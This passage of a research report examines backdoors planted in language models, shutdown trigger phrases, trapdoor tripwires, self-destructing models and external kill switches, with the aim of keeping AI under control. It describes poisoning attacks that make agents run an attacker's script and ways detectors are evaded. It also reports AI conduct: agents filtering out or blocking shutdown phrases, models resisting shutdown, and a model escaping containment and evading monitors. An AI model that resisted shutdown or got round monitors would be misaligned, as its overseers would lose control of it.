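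Just after the weakness was planted, strings that resembled its trigger sometimes activated it too. Continued training on clean text quickly corrected this, which a developer would welcome, and weakened the real trigger only slowly.

A backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning was much less durable. After 100,000 ordinary examples, the trigger for harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B almost never worked. Souly and colleagues' finding that a constant number of examples is enough to plant a backdoor therefore does not show that the trigger will last.

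Long training can also make a hook harder to replant. In the same model, 20 triggered examples were enough to plant a hook at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after training on ordinary data. With at least 100, planting at the end worked well unless the learning rate had fallen close to zero, as it does in many training schedules. A company that replants a faded hook may therefore need more examples than it used the first time.

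### From pretraining through alignment

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a stage often called alignment. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive alignment in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then aligned them with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

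Two of the three triggers still produced their planted behaviour after alignment. One made the models write gibberish, in up to 100% of cases, and the other made them repeat their prompt, including any private text in it. A false belief planted without a trigger also survived. The third trigger, meant to produce harmful answers, no longer measurably did so, although it still made the 7-billion-parameter model's answers less coherent.

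The gradient account explains this pattern well. Alignment trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the trigger for harmful answers, but it does little to discourage writing gibberish after a strange string. A refusal trigger should last at least as well as the gibberish one, because alignment rewards refusals. An access lock on harmful knowledge is more vulnerable, because alignment would teach the model to refuse even when given the key.

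Souly and colleagues also found that training directly against a planted response weakened it. They took models with a trigger that made them switch to German and fine-tuned them to do the opposite, answering German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the trigger's activation rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more likely to repeat their prompts, but size had no clear effect on the other behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues later found a much stronger relationship with size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text to plant a trigger that makes an agent download and run an attacker's script, then turned the models into command-line agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The table shows the share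 of triggered requests on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Trigger: a file path containing a company's name | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through later training. The larger model may have lost less during supervised fine-tuning, or it may have learned more from the poisoned text to begin with. Their results can't separate these explanations because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test before fine-tuning, so the activation rate was low at every size. After fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the activation rate was 92.0% after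 supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

Counting a success in any of 32 attempts suits an attacker, who can wait for one to work. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$
1 - (1-p)^{32}
$$

which reaches 92.7% when *p* is only about 8%. If some requests always work and others never do, the rate on a single attempt could be as high as 92.7%. A developer with a shutdown trigger would need the single-attempt rate.

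How well the trigger worked depended heavily on the form of the poisoned text. Some documents stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary prose, while others showed example conversations in which an assistant followed it. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of requests when the documents stated the rule and 3.2% when they showed examples. Hu and colleagues think that fine-tuning easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but not a belief about the world. De la Fuente and Conmy saw a similar difference between training on principles and training only on good answers.

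The amount of poisoned text mattered more here than in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts, though Souly and colleagues had needed just 250 documents to make models produce gibberish. Running a particular command is a more complex response than producing gibberish, and it also had to survive all of alignment training. Making a hook last may take far more examples than planting it.

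### Whether a successor inherits the hook

A company that trains a new model from scratch can plant its hook again, and the results on model size suggest that this should still take few resources as models grow. It can also pass the hook on through distillation, as long as the prompts include the trigger.

A successor model can also learn the hook again if its pretraining data includes the documents that planted it. A filter for strange or repetitive text could remove those documents without anyone noticing, since such filters are designed to catch gibberish and random strings.

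The experiment with stated rules suggests that a hook could also spread by accident. If a company's shutdown phrase leaks and many websites explain what it does, those pages may enter the training data of later models, including other companies' models. The low rate from 2,500 documents suggests that a few articles would not be enough, but nobody has tested this with a shutdown phrase.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. This is more plausible for a model's general manner than for a secret trigger, because developers may reuse ordinary conversations as training data, and those conversations show the model's manner but don't contain the trigger.

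### Models that recognise their own triggers

A more capable model may learn facts about itself, including that it has a hook. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) defines backdoor self-awareness as a model's ability to state its own trigger correctly when the trigger is absent from the prompt. In the paper's test, the model must decide whether it has a backdoor and propose a trigger. Betley and colleagues had earlier used an easier test, in which they gave the model the planted response and asked it to write a prompt that would produce it. One form of fine-tuning meant to encourage self-awareness was not enough to produce it.

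A model's description of its hook can also be wrong. Basani and colleagues' model still reported a hidden behaviour after mostly losing it.

According to OpenAI, models also reason about the training process, including what a test is for and what it rewards. By the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model may also correctly recognise a test of alignment but wrongly conclude that following every instruction will earn the reward.

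A model capable of such reasoning might also treat a hook differently once it recognised it, though these examples don't involve planted triggers. A model that reasons before it answers might mistake a shutdown phrase for manipulation and decide to ignore it. Developers train models to ignore suspicious instructions in the text they read, which makes this mistake more likely. An agent that can edit its own software could filter out the phrase before it reaches the model. In reinforcement learning, the model's own responses determine what training can reinforce, so a model that recognised the trigger could influence whether the hook survives. A model that wanted its developers to stay in control could also use these abilities to preserve the hook.

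A simple formula shows how this could weaken a hook without any change to the learned link between trigger and response. Let *r* be the share of triggered inputs on which the model recognises the hook, *A₁* the activation rate when it does, and *A₀* the rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is then

$$
A = (1-r)\,A_0 + r\,A_1
$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hook works 99% of the time when the model doesn't recognise it and 60% when it does. If the model recognises it 5% of the time, the overall rate is 97%. If a more capable version recognises it half the time, the rate falls to about 80%. If recognition instead made the model more willing to halt, the rate would rise. The studies of scale measure only the overall rate, in models that mostly answer without long reasoning, so they don't show which would happen.

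### How far the results test Casper's hypothesis

Casper proposed in 2020 that even a superintelligent system could stably keep a planted weakness. The experiments are good evidence that developers can plant one, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters trained from scratch and in somewhat larger fine-tuned models. They also support the idea that a planted weakness can meet his requirement of doing little harm in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests at every size.

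The evidence for stability is much weaker. Some triggers survive alignment training, but others fade under ordinary fine-tuning, and experiments have found no consistent effect of model size. The models tested are also far less capable than the systems Casper had in mind. He mainly worried that a system might learn about its weakness and correct for it, but none of these experiments gave a model both knowledge of its trigger and a reason to resist it.

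The Go program KataGo is a closer match in ability, since it plays better than any human. It kept a general weakness despite training aimed at removing it, which shows that great skill at a task doesn't automatically remove a flaw. But nobody planted that weakness, and KataGo can't reason about its own training, so its failures can't show what a system would do if it understood the flaw.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers test whether backdoors last in much larger models by planting harmless ones in their own large pretraining runs, using different amounts of triggered text, and checking which still work at the end of the whole training process. A developer could also use such a model to test Casper's worry directly, by telling the model about its trigger and measuring whether the trigger then works less often.

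## Can a planted tripwire coexist with robustness training?

Unlike a shutdown trigger, which is safest when nobody outside the company finds it, a tripwire works only if an attacker finds it. Adversarial training searches for flaws in much the same way as attackers do, so it may find a tripwire and remove it before any attacker does.

### How a trapdoor catches an attacker

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) planted tripwires called trapdoors in image classifiers. An attacker usually follows the gradient to find a small change to a picture that makes the classifier put it in the class they want. A trapdoor is a false shortcut to that class that is easier to find than the classifier's natural flaws, and the defender knows which activations it produces in the network.

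To plant a trapdoor, the defender blends a faint pattern, such as a small square of random noise, into some training pictures and labels them with the class they want to protect. Training then lowers the sum

$$
\ell(F(x),\, y) + \lambda\, \ell(F(x + \Delta),\, y_t)
$$

where *F* is the classifier, *x* a picture with correct label *y*, *Δ* the pattern, *y_t* the protected class and *λ* the weight given to the trapdoor. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary pictures and the second teaches it the shortcut. Attackers plant backdoors in the same way.

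The defender then runs many pictures with the pattern through the classifier and averages their activations just before the final scores. This average is the trapdoor's signature, *S*. If *g(x)* stands for the activations of a new picture, the detector raises an alarm when

$$
\cos(g(x),\, S) > \phi
$$

The defender sets the threshold *φ* by measuring how closely ordinary pictures resemble the signature. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, *φ* is the similarity that only 5% of ordinary pictures exceed.

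Shan and colleagues tested six attack methods on handwritten digits, traffic signs, small photographs and faces. With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught between 94% and 100% of the attack pictures at a 5% false-alarm rate. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1.04%, even though the face classifier needed 1,283 trapdoors. In a traffic-sign classifier without a trapdoor, the detector's comparison did not separate attack pictures from ordinary ones, so the trapdoor evidently shaped the attacks.

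A 5% false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 pictures are attacks and the detector catches 94 of them. It also raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

### Attempts to remove or avoid trapdoors

Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a copy of the classifier but can't alter the one in use. The attacker can therefore remove the tripwire from the copy, search for pictures that fool the cleaned copy, and try them on the real classifier, but this attack worked poorly.

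| Where the attacker searched | Share of attacks that worked on the classifier in use |
|---|---|
| A copy with little-used neurons removed | Under 4.67% |
| A copy with the trapdoor unlearned | 0% to 6.7% |
| The original classifier, before planting | 0% to 3% |

Planting the trapdoor had apparently changed the classifier so much that attacks built on a clean version no longer worked on it. Training a substitute on the traffic-sign classifier's answers didn't help an attacker without the weights either, because the substitute inherited the trapdoor and the detector caught more than 95% of the resulting attacks. A language model's trigger rarely passes to a student trained on the model's answers, but this kind of substitute learns from queries near the boundaries between classes, where a trapdoor affects the answers.

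In all these tests the classifier in use kept its trapdoor, but a developer's updates would change that classifier. In the unlearning test, unlearning cut the trapdoor's activation rate from 99% to about 2%. The detector then caught only 7.42% of attacks on the cleaned traffic-sign classifier, barely more than its false-alarm rate, because the searches used in those attacks no longer ended near the trapdoor.

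The most successful attacks on trapdoors left them in place and avoided them. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, searched for images that fool the classifier but don't match the trapdoor signature the detector looks for. The basic version of the defense detected none of them, even with a threshold loose enough to allow 10% false alarms, and the work took two and a half hours. An attacker doesn't need to be told the signature, because searches that reliably lead to the trapdoor also reveal where it is.

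Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random sample of neurons, which the defender can change at any time. In their tests on handwritten digits, one of Carlini's attacks beat the basic version nearly 90% of the time and the version using 5% of the neurons about 40% of the time. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes a later attack on a version that ignores a random sample of neurons, and Shan and colleagues confirmed that this attack evaded their detector too. Trapdoors are therefore good at catching attackers who don't know about them but much weaker against those who do.

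### Why adversarial training should remove a trapdoor

Adversarial training on a classifier with a trapdoor should mostly find pictures that resemble the trapdoor's signature. Training on those pictures with correct labels would then work much like unlearning the trapdoor. This is an inference, because Shan and colleagues' removal tests did not include adversarial training. The best support for it is Niu and colleagues' defence, which used this kind of training to break backdoors.

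The trapdoor might fail as a tripwire even if its pattern still worked. In the settings that Shan and colleagues describe, the pattern can shift a pixel by about 25 brightness steps out of 255, while the attacks Carlini considered could shift it by only 8. Those attacks couldn't reproduce the pattern, but they can still move a picture far enough towards it to set off the detector. Adversarial training against shifts of up to 8 steps would make the classifier resist these smaller changes. A developer who tested only the full pattern might find it intact, even though real attacks no longer moved pictures close enough to it to set off the detector. Tests of a tripwire therefore have to include actual attacks.

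Adversarial training strengthened the triggers that Weng and colleagues kept in the training data, so a developer could try to preserve a trapdoor by keeping its pattern there too. As in Manoj and Blum's experiment, this should fail if the training's search for adversarial examples can reproduce the pattern. If it can't, the trapdoor could survive, but it would mainly catch attackers who make larger changes than the training allowed for.

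A developer could also plant the trapdoor after adversarial training. This avoids the immediate conflict, but the trapdoor gives attackers an easy way to cause a wrong answer, so the classifier's safety depends on the detector. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, when the detector was off, nearly all the attacks fooled the trapdoored classifiers more than 90% of the time. The next round of adversarial training could also erase the trapdoor.

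A trapdoor in a language model would work only if searches through text tended to find the planted string or one that acts like it. The trigger-finding competition suggests this is possible, although its contestants knew that each model had a backdoor. Because a successful string may share no tokens with the planted one, a detector would have to compare activations rather than words. Adversarial training with readable prompts might not remove a trapdoor made of random tokens.

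### Models built to fail when someone retrains them for harm

Another type of tripwire reacts to training instead of to an input. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed models that anyone can use for their intended purpose but that are hard to adapt to a harmful one. They measured the advantage that a pretrained model gives an attacker with *n* examples:

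$$
\mathcal{E}^n(\theta) = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta_{\text{random}}, D_n)\big)
$$

*M* is performance on the harmful task, *D_n* is the attacker's data, and *f* is a fine-tuning method; the attacker chooses the best one available. The defence succeeds completely if the advantage is zero or less, because the attacker then does no better than by starting from random weights.

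Henderson and colleagues rehearse the attack during training. They fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the harmful task, then change the original weights so that this fine-tuning would work poorly. They tested this on a very small language model that reads professional biographies, trying to let it identify a person's profession but not their gender. All pronouns were replaced with neutral ones. Even after 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings, the attacker did about as well as with a random model. Rehearsing 16 steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The experiment covered only one small model and one harmful task that the defenders knew in advance, and it didn't test whether users could still fine-tune the model for a range of other purposes.

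Despite the name, that model doesn't destroy itself. Later versions for large language models come closer. SEAM, the method in Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, links harmful learning to the loss of general ability. Let *g_a* be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and *g_b* the gradient on ordinary ones. One step of harmful fine-tuning changes the ordinary loss by about

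$$
\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b
$$

SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful answers and for the ordinary loss point in opposing directions. Their product, which is the overlap from the gradient account, is then negative, so every step towards harmful answers raises the ordinary loss. SEAM also makes the model unlearn harmful answers beforehand, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way.

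Harmless fine-tuning had little effect on this trap. After fine-tuning on four ordinary tasks, the protected Llama 2 7B model scored within 1.5 percentage points of the unprotected one on three of them and 3.3 points higher on the fourth. Training on 2,000 sensitive but harmless requests didn't set it off either.

The next table shows what happened when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on kinds of harm that SEAM's training had not covered. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score, and ability is the average result on four general tests.

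| Learning rate | Harmfulness, unprotected | Ability, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The strongest attack ruined the model, but the gentlest, which used the lowest learning rate, partly succeeded. The result met Wang and colleagues' definition of a compromised model, with harmfulness above 10% and ability above 30%. The trap can also block an attack without any visible collapse. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% without SEAM. Ability stayed at 50.8%, so a company watching for a loss of ability would not have noticed the attempt.

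*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more obvious failure. The method simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that such steps make it repeat the word "error" whatever the prompt. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 2.5% of test prompts, compared with 43.8% without the trap. With 500 examples the rates were 11.3% and 65.5%, so the protection had begun to weaken. After harmless fine-tuning, average accuracy across three models was within one percentage point of normal on each of three tasks.

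A collapse like this can alert a company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers. If the weights are public, only the attacker sees the collapse, so the trap can deter the attacker but not alert the company.

### Outside tests of these traps

Defences of this kind tend to look weaker when other researchers test them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. This is a hard test for a self-destructing model, because the attacker can look for settings that avoid the collapse.

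One of the defences Hossain and colleagues tested, SDD, is meant to make a model's answers worse as harmful fine-tuning proceeds. On two of three models, average harmfulness after the attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level with SDD, on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR, which adapts Henderson and colleagues' approach to large language models, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version of TAR released by its inventors did somewhat better against the worst attack, but the model answered only 18% of the test questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues didn't test SEAM or CTRAP.

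*A Few Steps Further* (2026) found that continued harmful fine-tuning wore down every defence it tested, over 72 runs on four models. At the highest learning rate, six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness. According to the paper, each defence protects only a limited region around the original weights, or only against a short rehearsed attack, and enough training moves the model beyond that protection.

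The same explanation suggests that a developer's own adversarial training is unlikely to make the model collapse by accident, because it usually teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what sets off the trap. But it still changes the weights, and the opposing gradients that SEAM creates may not persist afterwards. Wang and colleagues' results show that the model keeps its abilities after harmless fine-tuning, but they don't show that the trap still works. To find out, a developer would have to fine-tune a copy of the updated model on harmful examples and see whether it collapses.

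### Hidden behaviour that harmless fine-tuning switches on

Fine-tuning can also activate a planted behaviour when the user has no harmful purpose. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this as an attack in *Watch Your Steps*. They simulated fine-tuning during training, as was done for the self-destructing models, but used ordinary data, so that the planted behaviour would appear only after a user trained the model further.

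In one test, the planted behaviour was mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers. The small model Phi-2 did this in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps, the rate was 47.2% when the fine-tuning data was code, 65.3% when it was mathematics and 43.8% when it was medical questions. Fine-tuning on Alpaca-style general instructions left the rate at 0.6%, because those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. In another test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 3.1% of jailbreak attempts before fine-tuning and 94.7% after fine-tuning on mathematics. The same fine-tuning raised the rate in the normal version of the model from 4.4% to 24.2%.

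Gloaguen and colleagues also planted excessive refusal, which is closer to a control hook. A developer could in principle release a model that starts refusing requests once someone fine-tunes it. But a hospital's harmless fine-tuning could set off this tripwire as well as an attacker's, and the advertising results suggest that whether it triggered would depend on the fine-tuning data. Tests before release would also miss it, so a company that builds on another developer's model has to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, including tests of behaviour unrelated to the new task.

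## Are shutdown triggers harder to keep than other triggers?

In reinforcement learning, a model that stops partway through a task usually loses the reward for finishing it. A trigger that only changes the model's style still lets the model finish the task. If a shutdown trigger appears during reinforcement learning and nobody has adjusted the reward, training directly discourages the model from obeying the trigger. Training can still weaken the hook if the trigger never appears, but only indirectly, by changing weights that the hook shares with other behaviors.

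The trigger can get into training in ordinary ways. A developer might mix triggered tasks into the data to maintain the hook but forget to change how the program scores them, or an agent might read a web page that contains the trigger phrase.

### How reward wears the trigger away

Suppose that finishing a task earns 1, stopping earns 0, and the shutdown phrase appears in 5% of episodes, an episode being one attempt at a task. The model always finishes unless it halts. If it halts on the phrase with probability *p*, its average reward is

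$$
1 - 0.05\,p
$$

so a model that always obeys the phrase earns 0.95 and one that ignores it earns 1.

The simplest kind of policy-gradient training makes a response more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. With a step size of 1, each triggered episode lowers the margin in favour of halting by *p*(1 − *p*) on average. The factor 1 − *p* appears because the model earns a reward only when it finishes a task despite the phrase, which rarely happens when *p* is close to 1. The table shows how the margin changes for a hook that starts with a margin of 8.

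| Episodes of training | Margin | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 37,700 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 56,800 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 59,400 | 3 | 95% |
| 59,900 | 0 | 50% |
| 60,500 | −3 | 5% |

The phrase works almost perfectly for most of the run, then its success rate falls from 95% to 5% in about 1,000 episodes. A developer who tested it every 10,000 episodes would find it working 99.8% of the time at 50,000 and about a third of the time at 60,000. Planting the hook firmly delays this drop considerably, since a hook that started with a margin of 3 would fall to 50% after only about 520 episodes. A smaller step size would increase all these episode counts without changing the pattern.

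The obvious fix is to reward the model for halting. If halting on the phrase also earns 1, training no longer discourages it, and if halting earns more, training strengthens the hook. But the right reward differs from task to task. On a task where the model succeeds 70% of the time, an attempt earns 0.7 on average and halting earns 1, so an agent that can trigger its own shutdown, perhaps by writing the phrase into notes it will read later, earns more by doing so. If the reward for halting is too small, the agent earns more by keeping the phrase from reaching it. In the original example, blocking the phrase raises the average reward from 0.95 to 1, even for a model that would halt every time it read the phrase.

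*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the general difficulty of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Its theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so sets back their own goals.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

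In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong showed that whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions can depend on its learning rule. They treat an interruption as a temporary override, in which an operator presses a button and the agent follows a fixed policy, such as standing still. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

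Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay inside even though its owner wanted it to carry boxes.

Two standard learning rules treat this differently. Both keep a table *Q(s, a)* that estimates the long-run reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the old estimate towards a target made of the reward *r* and the estimated value of what comes next, discounted by *γ*:

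$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:} \quad & r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \\
\text{Sarsa:} \quad & r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})
\end{aligned}
$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation *s′*, whatever the robot actually does there. Leaving aside discounting and later rewards, it gives a trip outside a value of 1, because the best action there is to carry the box. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, which is a forced stop half the time, so it gives the trip a value of 0.5 and the robot learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the update with one drawn from the robot's own policy. They prove that Q-learning and the corrected rule, Safe Sarsa, are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

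The proofs rely on strong assumptions. The reward must be bounded and correctly describe the task. The world must have a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often while its random exploration falls toward zero.

That last requirement means the button must sometimes fail during learning, or the agent might never explore the situations that interruptions cut off. In one version of the proof, the chance of failure is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a situation. If it starts at 10%, it reaches 1% after 100 visits and 0.1% after 10,000. Orseau and Armstrong also extend a weaker form of the guarantee to an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic, computable world, which shows that great ability alone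 doesn't make an agent resist interruption.

The result doesn't directly apply to language models. Developers usually train these models with methods that adjust the policy directly, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Their button also overrides the agent from outside, whereas a model's response to a planted shutdown phrase is part of the policy that training changes.

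A developer could borrow the idea by having the training program force the halt whenever the phrase appears and leave those episodes out of the update. This would remove the direct pressure but would not reinforce the hook. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes is likely to bias learning too. For instance, if staff mostly halt an agent when its work is going wrong, the remaining episodes make its methods look better than they are.

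### Making shutdown the goal

Another approach is to build agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, as Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. Developers get useful work from such an agent by blocking shutdown until it has done enough. Training for competence then doesn't conflict with shutdown, because the agent reaches shutdown by doing good work.

The obstacles can also make an agent shut itself down if it gains a dangerous ability. For example, if the developers fear that the agent will learn to hack, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent that learned to hack that well would then open the safe and switch itself off.

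The main objection is that the agent may manipulate people into shutting it down, or behave so badly that they have to. Goldstein and Robinson answer that developers can make misbehaviour a poor way to get shut down, for example by shutting the agent down slowly and leaving it barely running for a while. They also argue that this kind of failure ends with the agent off, so its developers can try again. That argument is weaker if the misbehaviour does serious harm before anyone reacts.

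Training could also instil a slightly different goal from the intended one. An agent rewarded for pressing a button may come to value the pressing itself, then disable the button so that it can keep pressing it forever. An agent that values the number of times it shuts down would have a reason to make sure someone keeps restarting it. An agent that wants to shut down may also resist having that goal removed, so developers who gain an off-switch may lose the ability to correct the agent in other ways.

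Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the proposal into a design with two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can break out of it and reach a simple shutdown button just outside. The agent's first goal is to press the button and its second is to help its users, so it does useful work unless it can reach the button and switch itself off.

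Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to prevent dangerous systems:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker set below it that is already enough to reach the button.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That system presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but each is hard to guarantee. Developers have to foresee every dangerous ability, and progress must not jump past the level at which the warning comes. The last assumption depends on people, who may respond to the warning by strengthening the inner sandbox and continuing. Society might also come to depend on a system that later reaches the button.

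Conitzer raises a further problem, which is that reward may again work against shutdown. If earlier training taught a model to complete every objective and a developer then gives it the shutdown goal as an instruction, the model may postpone shutdown until it has finished its other work. Competence training is harmless to the shutdown goal only if it also counts shutdown as success. Neither proposal includes an experiment, so it is as uncertain whether a shutdown goal would survive further training as it is for a planted phrase.

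### Evidence from refusals and from shutdown tests

The closest evidence comes from experiments with refusal triggers, and the results are mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues found these triggers hard to block, but they were unusually fragile in some of the Backdoor4Good models. Both results may be because the triggers rely on the model's ordinary way of declining requests. That leaves less for a method that looks for something abnormal to detect, but it also means that an update that changes how readily the model declines can damage the hook.

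Neither experiment measures the pressure in the worked example, because both used fine-tuning on fixed examples and the model lost no reward by refusing. A direct test would plant a halt phrase in an agent, include the phrase in a known share of its episodes, and track the margin while training rewards only finished tasks.

Some recent models have failed to comply with shutdown instructions in tests. Those were ordinary instructions rather than planted triggers, but a model that is generally reluctant to stop has less of an existing tendency to shut down that a planted phrase could reinforce.

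Keeping mentions of shutdown out of the training data may not prevent that reluctance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines resistance to shutdown, including pleading, bargaining and seeking backups, as a target behaviour and pairs it with 32 forbidden keywords, among them "deactivate", "kill switch" and "survival". The aim is apparently to produce the behaviour from data that never mentions it. If this works, a developer who searched an update's training data for words about shutdown would find nothing wrong.

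### Why companies build kill switches outside the model

The kill switches that companies are building mostly act on the systems around a model. Axios reports that at OpenAI, a second AI system reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI rebuilt this process after agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

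Other products cut off what an agent needs to run. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and that blocks the agent's credentials. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched a switch that stops agents on a customer's network and prevents them from restarting, but only when a person gives the order. It leaves the agent's code in place and cuts the agent's access to the AI models that make its decisions, according to the CNBC report *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026).

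Unlike a trained phrase, these controls are ordinary software and hardware, so further training can't erase them. A company can use them on a model whose weights it has never seen, test them without worrying about what the last model update changed, and repair them without retraining the model.

Training can still affect how well they work. An agent that loses reward whenever a monitor stops it may learn to behave in ways the monitor misses. In Anthropic's tests, which Axios also describes, monitoring already missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model escaped a restricted training environment in September through a gap in network filtering, and that the company's kill switch failed.

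A trigger phrase planted in the model could back up an external shutdown switch, even if the phrase is too unreliable to use alone. If the switch fails 10% of the time, the phrase fails 30% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail together only 3% of the time. But the failures might not be independent, because an agent that has taken over the software around it could disable the switch and filter out the phrase.

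Lawmakers have so far focused on the ability to stop a system, whatever the method. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the thresholds as more than $100 million in training compute and, for systems offered to others, at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

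The bill was still in committee in late November. It covers incidents outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test of an unreleased model. Reinforcement learning may also be weakening the effect of a planted phrase while a model is still unreleased. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch.

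### Reaching every copy

A shutdown phrase stops only the copies of a model that read it, as Chen conceded when he proposed the idea. Companies routinely run many copies at once. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that engineers avoid any single point of failure so that a service keeps running when some machines lose power. Anyone trying to stop such a system has to find and disable each part. Software is also easy to copy, and people may spread a dangerous system before anyone recognises the danger.

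The number of copies makes reliability much more demanding. If the phrase stops each copy with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all *n* of them is

$$
p^n
$$

If a shutdown phrase works 99% of the time on each copy of a model, and failures are independent, the chance of stopping every copy is 37% for 100 copies and 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 1,000, the phrase would have to work about 99.999% of the time on each. Sending it twice would help if failures were random, but not if a copy's operator filters it out. One surviving copy may be enough to restart the others.

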